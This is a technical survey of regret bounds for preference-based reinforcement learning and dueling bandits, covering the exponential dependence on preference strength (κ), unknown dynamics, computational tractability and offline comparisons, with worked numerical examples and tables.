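- The argument shows that the bound fails with probability at most δ(1 + log₂T), which is larger than δ. For δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, this is 0.71. To be 95% certain, the learner must replace δ with about 0.0035.

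With κλ = 4B², the corrected bound is

R_T ≤ ( 8κβ_T + 2α ) √( 2Td log( 1 + T/d ) ).

Here β_T also uses differences of length 2B, so its inner logarithm becomes log(1 + T/d). The order is still κd√T.

### The lower bound

No algorithm can improve on d√T regret in the worst case by more than a constant factor. To see why, suppose each of the d weights is either +Δ or −Δ, and a policy's features can be any vector of length at most 1. Each feature of the best policy has size 1/√d and the same sign as its weight, so the learner has to find d signs.

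Because the feature vectors have limited length, the learner can't test every weight strongly in every round. Over T rounds, each weight gets the equivalent of about T/d comparisons, which leaves an error of order √(d/T). If each weight is ±Δ, with Δ about the size of this error, the learner will often get signs wrong. Each wrong sign adds about Δ/√d to the regret per round. With d weights and T rounds, the total regret is of order Δ√d · T, which equals d√T when Δ = √(d/T).

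Pacchiano and his co-authors rely on a lower bound of this kind for bandits with numerical rewards, together with a known reduction from rewards to preferences. Others have proved such a bound directly for comparisons. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) sets Δ = ⅙√(d/(2T)) and shows that, for some choice of signs, regret is at least d√T/(24√2). *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022) proves a lower bound of order d√T even for weak regret, when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and each feature lies between −1 and 1. Saha and Gopalan's lower bound is only of order √(dT) because it applies to a limited number of items.

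The hard cases in these proofs are unusual. With two features and 10,000 rounds, the Δ in the 2024 paper is 0.0017, so the person prefers the best possible option to the worst only 50.1% of the time. Each round adds very little regret, but the learner needs a huge number of answers to learn her preferences. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) points out that, for numerical rewards, the standard proof for the unit ball also uses only weights very close to zero, and that the difficulty of other cases depends on the length of the weight vector.

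Choices in these hard cases are nearly even, but κ is large only when some choices are nearly certain. The lower bound therefore gives no reason to think that regret must grow with κ.

### The bound in numbers

Theorem 1 has explicit constants, so we can calculate what it guarantees. Take two features, B = W = 1, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, with the smallest penalty the theorem allows, λ = B/κ. By the paper's definition, κ is 5.09. Then:

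- β_T = 0.44 + √(3.0 + 34.1) = 6.53, so 4κβ_T = 133.
- α = 20 √(2 × 22.1) = 133, so 2α = 266.
- The square root on the right is √(40,000 × 6.89) = 525.

The bound is (133 + 266) × 525, or about 209,000. Regret can never exceed 2BWT, which is 20,000 here, so the bound is about ten times too large to give a useful guarantee. Two-thirds of it comes from α, the allowance for the difference between sampled and average features.

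The table shows the same calculation for longer runs, both for the theorem as published and for the corrected version, in which κ is 9.52.

| Rounds T | Highest possible regret | Theorem 1 as published | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 209,000 | 473,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 million | 3.2 million | 7.0 million |
| 100,000,000 | 200 million | 44 million | 92 million |

The published bound first falls below the highest possible regret at about 3.1 million comparisons, and the corrected bound does so at about 17.5 million. A person making one comparison every four seconds, forty hours a week, would need about 20 months to make 3.1 million.

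An upper bound can be far above an algorithm's actual regret. At T = 10,000, the 2024 paper's lower bound is only 5.9, so the two bounds are very far apart. But the large constants are also part of the algorithm, because the learner uses them to decide which policies to drop.

Suppose the average features of the available policies fill a disc of radius 1, and the true weight vector has length 1. The fitted weights have length at most 1, so the estimated lead of one policy over another is at most the distance between their features. The learner can therefore drop a policy only if V̄ has an eigenvalue greater than γₜ². With the published constants and T = 10,000, γₜ is always above 150, so that eigenvalue must exceed 22,500. Each round adds at most 4 to V̄ in one direction, and the learner always chooses the less tested of the two directions, so neither eigenvalue gets much above 20,000 and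 the learner never drops a policy.

The learner therefore drops no policies in 10,000 rounds. It keeps comparing policies at opposite ends of the disc, whose average score is 0, while the best policy scores 1, so its regret grows by 1 each round and reaches 10,000. If it planned for a million rounds instead, it could not drop its first policy until about round 26,000. A smaller multiplier would let it drop bad policies much earlier, as in the robot example, but the proof would no longer guarantee that the best policy survives.

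The theorem is thus of little use for deciding how many comparisons to collect, and we can't use it to predict which algorithm will work best in practice. In Saha and Gopalan's experiments, Maximum-Informative-Pair often had lower regret than their staged algorithm, although its theoretical bound was worse.

The bound is more useful for showing how regret scales. For any true weights within the limit W, the average loss per round tends to zero. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the bound, while adding states or policies doesn't change it as long as B and κ stay the same. The lower bound is also of order d√T, so a better algorithm could reduce only the constants, the logarithms or the factor κ. Improving on d√T itself requires an easier problem or additional information, such as comparisons collected earlier.

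## Must regret grow exponentially with the strength of preferences?

The regret bound for LPbRL is of order κd√T, and κ grows exponentially with the largest possible score gap. If scores are at most M = BW in absolute value, κ is about e²ᴹ, or 22,000 at M = 5. The guarantee is therefore weakest when some policies are obviously bad. Yet those policies should be the easiest to avoid, because they lose almost every comparison with the best policy and the learner can drop them without knowing the exact gap.

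LPbRL multiplies its margin of error by κ, so it drops policies very late. With κ = 22,000, two features, B = 1, W = 5 and δ = 0.05, it can't drop any policy in the first billion comparisons, even one that scores 10 below the best. Removing κ from the regret bound therefore requires a different algorithm as well as a new proof.

### Why late comparisons are informative

If a round has average regret ρ, the shortfalls of its two policies add up to 2ρ, so their scores differ by at most 2ρ. As a learner improves, it therefore compares policies with nearly equal scores, where the logistic curve is steepest, and soon stops making the comparisons where the slope can fall to its worst case, 1/κ. At ρ = 0.1, for example, the slope is at least 0.247, close to its maximum of 0.25.

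Both policies have to be good for this to work. If the learner compares the best policy with one that scores 10 less, it learns almost nothing from the answer, even though the round's weak regret is zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits* that a learner should control the regret of both options even if only the first one matters.

The choice of opponent also decides how much the learner can find out about a single policy. Suppose it wants to know whether a policy scores 8 or 10:

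| Opponent's score | Chance of winning with a score of 8 | Chance of winning with a score of 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, tested the effect on a language model. One version of the training compared two answers from the current model, while the other compared an answer from the current model with one from the initial model. After two rounds, the two versions beat the initial model about equally often (87.0% and 86.8% of the time), but the average reward was −3.35 for the first and −4.09 for the second. Comparisons with the weak initial model had trained the second version to beat that model but not to improve much beyond it.

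A more serious objection concerns the early rounds. Before the learner knows which policies are good, it may make many comparisons whose outcomes are nearly certain, and the argument so far does not bound how many it makes.

### Logistic bandits

Researchers first dealt with this problem in logistic bandits, where the learner shows one option at a time and observes a yes or a no, such as a click. Early bounds were of order κ√T. Faury and colleagues reduced the bound to order d√T + κd² by weighting each answer by the local slope of the logistic curve. Because κ no longer multiplies the main term, its contribution to the average loss per round soon fades. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2021) sharpened the main term to d√(σ′*T), where σ′* is the slope at the best option, and proved a lower bound of the same order. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) shows that simple regret must be at least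 of order d√(σ′*/T).

The slope at the best option, σ′*, can be tiny in a logistic bandit. If people click on the best advertisement once in a thousand views, σ′* is about 0.001, and the responses stay uninformative however much the learner improves. Regret is still low because it is measured in lost clicks, and a large error in score loses few clicks where the curve is flat.

Comparisons are different because the learner chooses both options. When it compares the best option with an equally good one, the slope of the logistic function is ¼, however strong the preferences are.

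Several papers extended these ideas to comparisons. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) improves an earlier bound for neural-network rewards from κd√T to d√(κT), where d is an effective number of features. The new bound still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent. For linear scores, Zhang and colleagues credit a 2025 algorithm with a bound whose main term is of order dM^(3/2)√T, which is polynomial in M.

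### Two algorithms for comparisons

In September 2026, Ben Yahmed and colleagues published an algorithm called GINOP for bandits in which the learner picks two options, x and x′. It fits a reward function f̂ by maximum likelihood and builds a likelihood confidence set around it. Let ω(x, x′) be the largest disagreement between any two functions in the set about the score gap. GINOP plays the pair with the largest value of

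f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

It therefore favors options that look good but whose difference is uncertain. Unlike LPbRL, it does not multiply the uncertainty by κ.

The proof bounds average regret in score. For linear scores with features of length at most 1, it has four steps:

1. The selection rule guarantees that the regret of a round, ρₜ, is at most the uncertainty of the pair, ωₜ.
2. Let gₜ be the true score gap in round t. If we weight each round by the local slope, the sum Σ √σ′(gₜ) ωₜ is of order d√T, without κ. The unweighted sum Σ ωₜ² is of order κd³.
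3. The gap gₜ is at most 2ρₜ, and σ′ changes by at most ¼ for each unit of score. Hence σ′(gₜ) ≥ ¼ − ρₜ/2, and taking square roots gives ½ ≤ √σ′(gₜ) + √(ρₜ/2).
4. Multiplying by ωₜ, adding up the rounds and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives R_T ≤ 2 Σ √σ′(gₜ) ωₜ + √( 2R_T Σ ωₜ² ).

Regret appears on both sides of the last inequality, and solving for it gives

R_T = Õ( d√T + κd³ ).

The early, near-certain comparisons account for the κd³ term. The main term matches the d√T lower bound only if we treat M as a constant. GINOP's confidence margin is proportional to 2M + 1, so the main term contains a factor of at least √M.

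In simulations with 10 features, 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier linear methods, including Maximum-Informative-Pair. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to κ, which makes the older algorithms explore too much.

Zhang and colleagues released their algorithm, SI-CDB, in the same month. It covers contextual bandits, in which the available options can change from round to round. The algorithm first chooses the option a with the highest fitted reward. It then chooses the option b that maximizes its own fitted reward plus twice the amount by which the fit might underestimate its lead over a. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two shortfalls add up to at most |e₁| + 2|e₂|, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors that two plausible reward functions make about the gap between a and b.

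The proof then splits the rounds by the size of these errors. When both are small, both options must be good, so the slope is close to ¼. When either is large, even a near-certain answer counts slightly against the function that made the error. A function can't stay plausible after too much evidence of this kind, which limits the number of such rounds. For linear scores, the result is

R_T = Õ( d√(MT) + d²M²κ² ).

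The second term contains κ², so it can dominate for a very long time. With M = 5 and d = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound, κd√T, falls below the highest possible regret after about 19 million rounds, GINOP's after about 18,000, and SI-CDB's after 2.4 billion. Neither paper proves that its exponential term is necessary.

### Rewards that are not linear

GINOP and SI-CDB also work for reward functions that are not linear in known features. There is no data matrix in that setting, so the proofs need another way to bound how often the learner can be uncertain.

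The usual tool is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of questions in which a learner whose predictions fit all the earlier answers could still mispredict each new one. For linear functions in d dimensions, it is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) proved in *Eluder dimension* that the eluder dimension of logistic models can grow exponentially with M, so proofs that rely on it can't remove κ. However, the growth is slow, and their lower bound rises above d − 1 only when M and d are both about 290, far beyond any realistic score range. The bound limits what this kind of proof can show, but it doesn't limit how well a learner can do.

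Their remedy is to count only small surprises. If the threshold for a surprise is at most about 1/(4κ), the count is again of order d, up to logarithms. The proof handles larger surprises separately, and these produce the added exponential term. SI-CDB's analysis uses this restricted count, called the localized eluder dimension.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the 2025 version of the argument needs the fitted function to be accurate for every option, but proves accuracy only for the options played. The number of rounds left over could then grow linearly with T. Bakhtiari and colleagues have since published a correction that revises a definition to limit the size of the surprises instead of the set of functions, so the objection no longer applies in its original form.

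Ben Yahmed and colleagues include the slope in their definition of the dimension. They measure a surprise by σ′(g)(g − ĝ)², where g is the true gap and ĝ the predicted one, so an error about a near-certain comparison counts for little. For linear scores, their dimension is of order d log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest surprise that counts.

### How the regret measure can hide κ

Some bounds avoid κ by measuring losses in win probability. Suppose the best policy scores 10 and a learner plays one that scores 8 in all of 10,000 rounds. Its regret depends heavily on the measure:

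| Loss measured in | Total after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Score | 20,000 |
| Win probability against the best policy | 3,808 |
| Win probability against a fixed opponent that scores 0 | 2.9 |

The learner behaves identically in all three rows. With the fixed opponent, its regret is so small that it would stay within a √T bound for about 12 million rounds.

The second measure is common in dueling bandits. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) uses it and calls it standard. Converting regret from this measure back to score multiplies it by only a factor of order M, so the measure can't mask an exponential factor.

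The third measure, regret in win probability, can hide an exponential factor. Both policies beat a weak opponent almost every time, so the loss in win probability may be about e²ᴹ times smaller than the loss in score. A bound on score regret always bounds regret in win probability too, because the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds ¼, as *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that optimizes preference regret to avoid the exponential factor. Chen and colleagues' work is part of this line, but they use regret against a fixed opponent only as an intermediate step. They prove that if a policy's answer scores at most 1 above the opponent's, the policy's shortfall in score is at most 40M times its shortfall in win probability. The exponential factor therefore disappears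 once the opponent is good enough.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, finds such an opponent in about 2M stages. In the first stage, the opponent is the reference policy, which may be very weak. The learner trains against it until it wins nearly as often as the best policy would. The result is typically at least 1 point better than the opponent and becomes the opponent for the next stage. After the last stage, the policy has a simple regret of at most ε in score, and the total number of comparisons is of order

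d(2M)⁷/ε², up to logarithms.

This is polynomial in M, but the seventh power is large. It is smaller than e²ᴹ only when the score range 2M exceeds about 21. The theorem also assumes that the preference probability is linear in d known features. With linear scores and a logistic curve, d might have to be very large, so the bound could still include part of the exponential growth through d. The theorem does not bound cumulative regret. A learner that spent its early rounds on SE-POPO and then played the resulting policy would have regret of order T^(2/3).

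In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, while two existing methods won 73.0% and 72.4%. Both answers came from the latest model, so these experiments did not test the staged opponents.

| Result | Setting | Loss measured in | Bound | Where exponential growth remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Score | κd√T | Main term |
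| Faury and colleagues | Bandit, one option | Click probability | d√T + κd² | Added term |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Bandit, two options | Score | d√T + κd³ | Added term |
| Zhang and colleagues | Contextual bandit, two options | Score | d√(MT) + d²M²κ² | Added term |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompts and answers | Score of the final policy | d(2M)⁷/ε² comparisons | Possibly in d |

### Policies with random trajectories

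The new results for comparisons cover only bandits, where each option has a fixed score. Chen and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. Bakhtiari and colleagues have a reinforcement learning bound whose main term does not contain κ, but their learner observes numerical costs.

For reinforcement learning from comparisons, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two alternatives to the κd√T regret bound of Pacchiano and his co-authors. Wu and Sun (2023) proved a bound of order d³√(κT) for environments with linear structure, and the 2025 paper lowers the d³ to d^(3/2). *Human-in-the-loop* has a bound of order d√(HT), which doesn't depend on κ, but it assumes a linear preference model.

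The argument about late comparisons can fail here, because two policies with equal average scores may produce trajectories with very different scores. Suppose the delivery robot can take a safe route that always scores 0 or a risky one that scores about +5 or −5 with equal probability. The outcome of every comparison between a safe trajectory and a risky one is then nearly certain, even though the two routes have about the same average score.

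Suppose the score of a bad run is known, and the robot must determine whether the risky route's average is 0.1 or −0.1. That depends on whether a good run scores 5.2 or 4.8, which the robot can estimate only from how often the person prefers the safe route to a good run. The table shows roughly how many comparisons it takes to separate the two cases by two standard errors.

| Risky route scores about | Comparisons needed |
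|---|---|
| ±1 | 260 |
| ±5 | 7,600 |
| ±10 | 1.1 million |

If these are the only two routes, no algorithm can avoid the exponential factor in the main term of the regret. When the risky route scores about ±M, detecting an average difference of ε between the routes takes about 1/(σ′(M)ε²) comparisons. If ε is about 1/√(σ′(M)T), it is hard to tell within T rounds which route is better on average, so in at least one of the two cases regret is of order εT, or about e^(M/2)√T.

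A third route that always scored about 5 would help, because the person could compare it with the good runs of the risky route. If neither the dynamics nor the policies are random, each policy has only one trajectory, so the bandit results apply directly.

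## What changes when the learner does not know the environment's dynamics?

LPbRL ranks policies by their average features, which it calculates from the dynamics. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics must estimate them from the trajectories it has run. It can then misjudge a policy because of errors in the reward weights, the average features, or both.

Suppose the delivery robot can enter a corridor that adds a hundred metres to its trip, but with probability q it gets stuck there and bumps into things four times. Entering then changes its average score by 2 − 4q. If it got stuck on four of its first ten visits, the estimated gain is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.6, so the robot can't tell whether to enter, even if it knows the weights exactly. To decide, it needs more trips through the corridor rather than more answers from the person.

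### A bonus for rarely visited states and actions

Pacchiano and colleagues extend LPbRL to unknown dynamics for environments with a finite number of states, |S|, and actions, |A|. The learner counts how often it has taken action a in state s, N(s, a), and estimates each transition probability by the share of those visits that led to each next state. It then gives each state-action pair a bonus, which is large when the count is small:

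ξ(s, a) = min( 2η, 4η √(U/N(s, a)) ), where U = H log(|S||A|) + log( 6 log N(s, a) / δ ).

Here η bounds the size of the quantity whose average the learner is estimating. LPbRL uses η = 2BW when choosing which policies to keep. The table gives the bonus for δ = 0.05 in an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps.

| Visits to the pair | Bonus, in multiples of η |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.99 |
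| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 |

A policy's bonus, b(π), is the average total of these bonuses along its trajectories in the estimated environment. For any fixed policy, the true and estimated average scores differ by at most b(π) with high probability.

Let φ̂(π) be the policy's average features in the estimated environment, and let Ṽ be the data matrix built from them. The learner keeps a policy π if, for every other policy π′,

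⟨φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′), wₜ⟩ + γₜ ‖φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′)‖_{Ṽ⁻¹} + b(π) + b(π′) ≥ 0.

Among the policies it keeps, it plays the pair that maximizes

γₜ ‖φ̂(π¹) − φ̂(π²)‖_{Ṽ⁻¹} + 2b(π¹) + 2b(π²).

A policy that visits unfamiliar states therefore tends to remain a candidate, and the learner tends to choose it. Running the policy raises the visit counts for those states, which lowers its bonus.

The multiplier γₜ also has an extra term, equal to twice the square root of the sum of the squared bonuses of all policies played so far. The term is needed because each past round contributed estimated features to Ṽ, and the early estimates were poor.

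These margins are wide. In the small environment, suppose the learner has visited all 40 state-action pairs equally often. One policy can lead another by at most 2BW, and the two bonuses alone exceed that until each pair has about 41,000 visits, which takes more than 160,000 rounds. Until then, the learner can't drop any policy, even if it knows the weights exactly. (The calculation uses the stricter value of δ that the rule requires.)

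### Theorem 2

As with known dynamics, the uncertainty of the chosen pair of policies bounds the regret of a round, but that uncertainty now includes the bonuses. The bonuses for a state-action pair that the learner visits N times add up to roughly 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is at most 2√N. Over all state-action pairs, the total grows like √(|S||A|HT). The squared bonuses add up to only about log N per state-action pair, so γₜ grows slowly.

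With powers of H collected, the theorem gives

R_T = Õ( κd√T + H²√(|S||A|dT) + H^(3/2)|S|√(|A|dT) ).

The first term is the regret from learning preferences and has the same order as before. The other two are the regret from learning the dynamics. Both contain √d because errors in the average features also widen the margin for the weights. The third term grows in proportion to |S| because the proof requires the estimated transitions to be accurate for every way of assigning values to the next state.

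The next table shows the factors that multiply √T, leaving out constants and logarithms, for 4 actions, 5 steps, 2 features, B = W = 1 and κ = 9.5. The last column shows when the bound falls below the highest possible regret.

| States | Preference term | Dynamics terms | Rounds until the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 540 | 78,000 |
| 100 | 19 | 3,900 | 3.8 million |
| 1,000 | 19 | 34,000 | 290 million |

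When preferences are mild, nearly all of the bound comes from the dynamics. Strong preferences can make the preference term larger than the dynamics terms. At BW = 5, κ is about 22,000 and the preference term is 44,000, while the dynamics terms for 100 states are about 19,000. The 19,000 includes a factor of BW that the theorem treats as constant.

The paper's abstract states a smaller bound, Õ((√d + H² + |S|)√(dT) + √(|S||A|TH)), but the proof supports only the larger one. The smaller bound omits κ and several factors of |S|, |A| and H. For ten states, it gives a factor of 66 instead of 559.

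The theorem has some problems of its own:

- It holds with probability 1 − 15δ, so 95% certainty requires δ = 0.0033.
- It seems to omit a term of order dH^(3/2)√(|S||A|T). The bonuses inside γₜ need a failure probability that shrinks exponentially with d, which adds about d to U. The published terms absorb this if d is at most |S|, but not if the features are the 40 state-action counts.
- The learner chooses among policies that use the history, but the proof allows for only |A|^|S| policies, which take one fixed action in each state. The paper also has a larger bonus that covers all policies at once. Using it throughout would probably fix the proof and change only logarithmic factors.

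Other researchers have built on this analysis. Macuglia and colleagues also separate regret into a preference part and a bonus part. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a different method to choose trajectories and obtains the same kind of bound, with slightly worse constants, for both known and unknown dynamics.

### Why nobody can run LPbRL as written

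LPbRL has to compare every policy with every other and then search all pairs of the policies that remain. In the small environment, the learner must choose an action at about 26 million possible histories, so there are 4 to the power of 26 million policies, a number with almost 16 million digits. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the algorithm computationally infeasible.

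Even when there are many policies, dynamic programming finds the best one without listing the others if the score is a sum of step rewards and the weights are known. It starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing the best action in each state given what will happen afterwards. In the small environment, this means evaluating 200 combinations of state, action and step.

Dynamic programming cannot maximize the uncertainty ‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖_{V⁻¹}. Suppose a robot starts in one of 50 rooms at random and can turn left or right. To maximize its average score, it can choose the better turn in each room separately. To maximize the length of its average feature vector, it has to consider all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of turns, because the contributions of different rooms can add up or cancel out.

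*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that maximizing a convex function like this one is NP-hard in general. It credits Efroni and colleagues (2021) with showing that such bonuses are intractable to optimize even with finitely many states and known dynamics. So the version of LPbRL for known dynamics has the same problem.

Wu and Sun (2024) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that it is unclear how to plan efficiently for history-dependent scores, even when the weights and dynamics are known. Most of the tractable methods below assume that the score is a sum over steps.

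### Adding noise to the fitted weights

Wu and Sun replace the search over pairs with random noise. They assume a linear environment, in which both the step reward and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. Any environment with finitely many states and actions fits this description if each state-action pair has its own feature, so that d = |S||A|. Each round of their algorithm, PR-LSVI, has five steps:

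1. Fit the weights to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw random weights from a normal distribution centred on the fit, with covariance σ²V⁻¹.
3. Find a policy by working backwards from the last step, with noise added to the estimated future values as well. Where the data are too sparse, use the highest possible future value instead.
4. Run this policy and the policy from the previous round.
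5. Ask the person to compare the two trajectories only if the answer is uncertain enough.

The noise is largest in directions that few comparisons have tested, so it makes the learner explore. It also leaves the score as a sum over steps, so dynamic programming still works.

For example, after its twenty comparisons the delivery robot had fitted weights of (1.39, −0.85) and V of about diag(10, 10). With σ = 2, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.63. Among the four policies from the earlier example, A is best in about 57% of draws, B in 41% and D in 1%. LPbRL also kept A and B and dropped D, but with random draws the robot only has to solve one ordinary planning problem per round.

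When the learner compares each new policy with the previous one, the proof needs to bound the regret of only one of the two, because each new policy becomes the previous one in the next round. The previous policy also does not depend on the current round's noise, as the proof requires. If both trajectories instead come from the same policy, as in the work of Christiano and his co-authors, they become more alike as the policy becomes less random, and comparing them provides less information.

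If the learner asks a question in nearly every round, the main term of the regret bound is of order d³H^(5/2)√((κ + W²)T). A second term, of order d^(17/2)H^(11/2)(κ + W²)^(3/2), does not grow with T. With one feature for each of the 40 state-action pairs and H = 5, this second term exceeds 10¹⁷. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its regret bound is too large to be useful for any realistic number of rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

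### How many questions the learner needs

The learner can run episodes without requesting a comparison and still learn about the dynamics from them. Its query complexity is the number of comparisons it requests. In PR-LSVI, the learner draws pairs of weight vectors from the noise distribution and calculates how much the score gap between the two trajectories differs, on average, from one vector in a pair to the other. It requests a comparison only if this average exceeds a threshold ε.

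Skipping questions adds at most about ε√d per round to the regret, and the number of questions is at most of order d⁴(κ + W²)²/ε². With ε = T^(−β) and β at most ½, regret grows like T^(1−β) and the number of questions like T^(2β). The table shows this trade-off for a million rounds, leaving out the other factors.

| β | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2/5 | 4,000 | 63,000 |
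| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 |

Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues (2023) showing that no algorithm can improve on these powers of T in the worst case. An algorithm that guarantees √T regret must sometimes ask a number of questions proportional to T.

Wu and Sun propose Thompson sampling for nonlinear environments. The learner keeps a posterior over rewards and dynamics, draws a reward function and a dynamics model from it, and plans as if they were true. The guarantee bounds regret averaged over the prior, and calculating the posterior can require a lot of computation. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies a similar method, with a bound that is also polynomial in κ.

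### A planning oracle and batches of questions

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a planning oracle to handle the environment. The oracle can be any reinforcement learning algorithm that returns a nearly optimal policy for given reward weights. The learner fits the weights, adds noise to them, calls the oracle, and compares the resulting policy with the previous one. The regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors.

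The proof requires the noisy weights to be optimistic often enough, where optimistic means that the best policy's lead over the opponent under those weights is at least its true lead. If the noise is wide enough, this happens with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 9%, in each round. The required width adds a factor of √d to the regret. The bound contains √κ instead of κ because of the sharper confidence set of Lee and colleagues, not the noise.

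The next table compares the preference terms of the three algorithms, without H, constants or logarithms.

| Algorithm | Factor multiplying √T | d = 2, κ = 9.5 | d = 40, κ = 9.5 | d = 40, κ = 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL | κd | 19 | 380 | 880,000 |
| PR-LSVI | d³√κ | 25 | 197,000 | 9.5 million |
| Planning oracle | √(κd³) | 9 | 780 | 38,000 |

The oracle method can therefore have a better bound than LPbRL, but its regret counts only the policies that the learner submits for comparison. It excludes any episodes the oracle needs to learn the dynamics by trial and error, which is why |S| and |A| do not appear in the bound. The learner also calls the oracle in every round, and the paper leaves open whether fewer calls would be enough.

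The same paper gives a version of the algorithm that asks questions in batches. The learner collects pairs of trajectories without asking about them until the determinant of the data matrix would have grown by a factor of 1 + C. It then selects questions from the batch, which several people can answer at the same time, and updates its fit. Batching multiplies the regret bound by only about √(1 + C), and the number of batches grows logarithmically with T. With two-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, λ of about 1 and C = 1, the learner needs at most about 24 batches in 10,000 rounds.

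The learner selects questions by D-optimal design, a statistical method that maximizes the determinant of the data matrix. It repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant most and stops when the determinant reaches the value that asking about every pair once would have given. Suppose a batch has 98 pairs with the feature difference (1, 0) and two with (0, 1), and the data matrix starts as the identity. Asking about every pair once gives a determinant of 99 × 3 = 297. If the learner alternates between the two kinds of pair, the determinant reaches 306 after 33 questions.

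To do so, it has to ask about the two rare pairs eight times each. The theory treats each answer as independent, but a person who sees the same pair again may repeat her earlier answer from memory.

The paper tests these methods on a simple task, balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with preferences generated from the task's built-in reward instead of by humans. Over 30 iterations, each with five pairs of trajectories, the learner used at most 150 comparisons. It performed competitively with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which used the true reward 4,915,200 times. The version with D-optimal design performed best and needed the fewest comparisons. The preference learner also used PPO as its planning oracle, so it still needed a lot of simulated experience, but with a fitted reward instead of the true one.

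### Successors in 2026

A linear model of the environment can require as many features as there are states. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) instead assumes that rewards and transitions are smooth functions, described by a kernel that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. Its algorithm also explores by adding noise. According to the paper, a fixed bonus for a whole trajectory would not work because the learner has to choose an action before it knows the trajectory.

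The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret after T rounds is of order

T^(1 − (β−1)²/(2β(β+1))), up to logarithms,

where β > 1 is larger for smoother functions. At β = 3 the exponent is 0.83, so halving the average loss takes 64 times as many rounds. The exponent approaches ½ only for very smooth functions.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) keeps history-dependent scores and unknown dynamics, but fixes one side of each comparison to a known reference policy. The learner no longer has to search over pairs of policies, though planning for history-dependent scores is still difficult.

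*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) develops a practical planner for robots. It trains several neural networks each for the reward, the dynamics and the long-term value, and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. At each step, the planner simulates many action sequences and searches for the one with the highest sum of predicted reward, predicted final value and bonuses for all three kinds of uncertainty. It executes the first action of that sequence, then plans again. The reward and dynamics bonuses are sums over steps, so the planner avoids the norm that makes LPbRL intractable. Once the learner has used up its questions, it switches to a learned policy without bonuses.

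Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using simulated preferences. On most tasks, UBP2 succeeded earlier than methods without a dynamics model and planners without bonuses. Nabail and colleagues also prove sublinear regret, but the proof assumes Gaussian-process models with well-calibrated uncertainty. The experiments instead use neural networks, whose disagreement may not reflect their actual errors.

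## What prior information can constrain the learner?

The regret bounds so far are for learners that start without any data. In practice, a log of old comparisons, a reference policy trained on earlier data, or an existing service whose quality must not drop may constrain what the learner does.

### What old comparisons guarantee on their own

Suppose the learner has N stored comparisons and can't ask for more. For linear scores, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum likelihood weights ŵ satisfy

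√( (1/N) Σᵢ ⟨xᵢ, ŵ − w*⟩² ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / N ),

where C does not depend on N. The left side is the typical error in the score gaps of the stored pairs, so the fit becomes accurate for the kinds of comparison that people have already made.

The policy that looks best under this fit can still be bad. Suppose a robot has three routes, where A has a true score of 1 and B and C have true scores of 0. The log contains N − 1 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C. Route C wins its comparison with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, and when it does, the fit ranks C above A. A greedy learner, which picks the route with the highest fitted score, therefore chooses C at least about 27% of the time. Its expected loss stays near 0.27 however large N is, because the extra comparisons are all between A and B. Zhu and colleagues prove a result of this kind, in which the greedy policy's expected loss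 is at least 0.1 for every N > 1.

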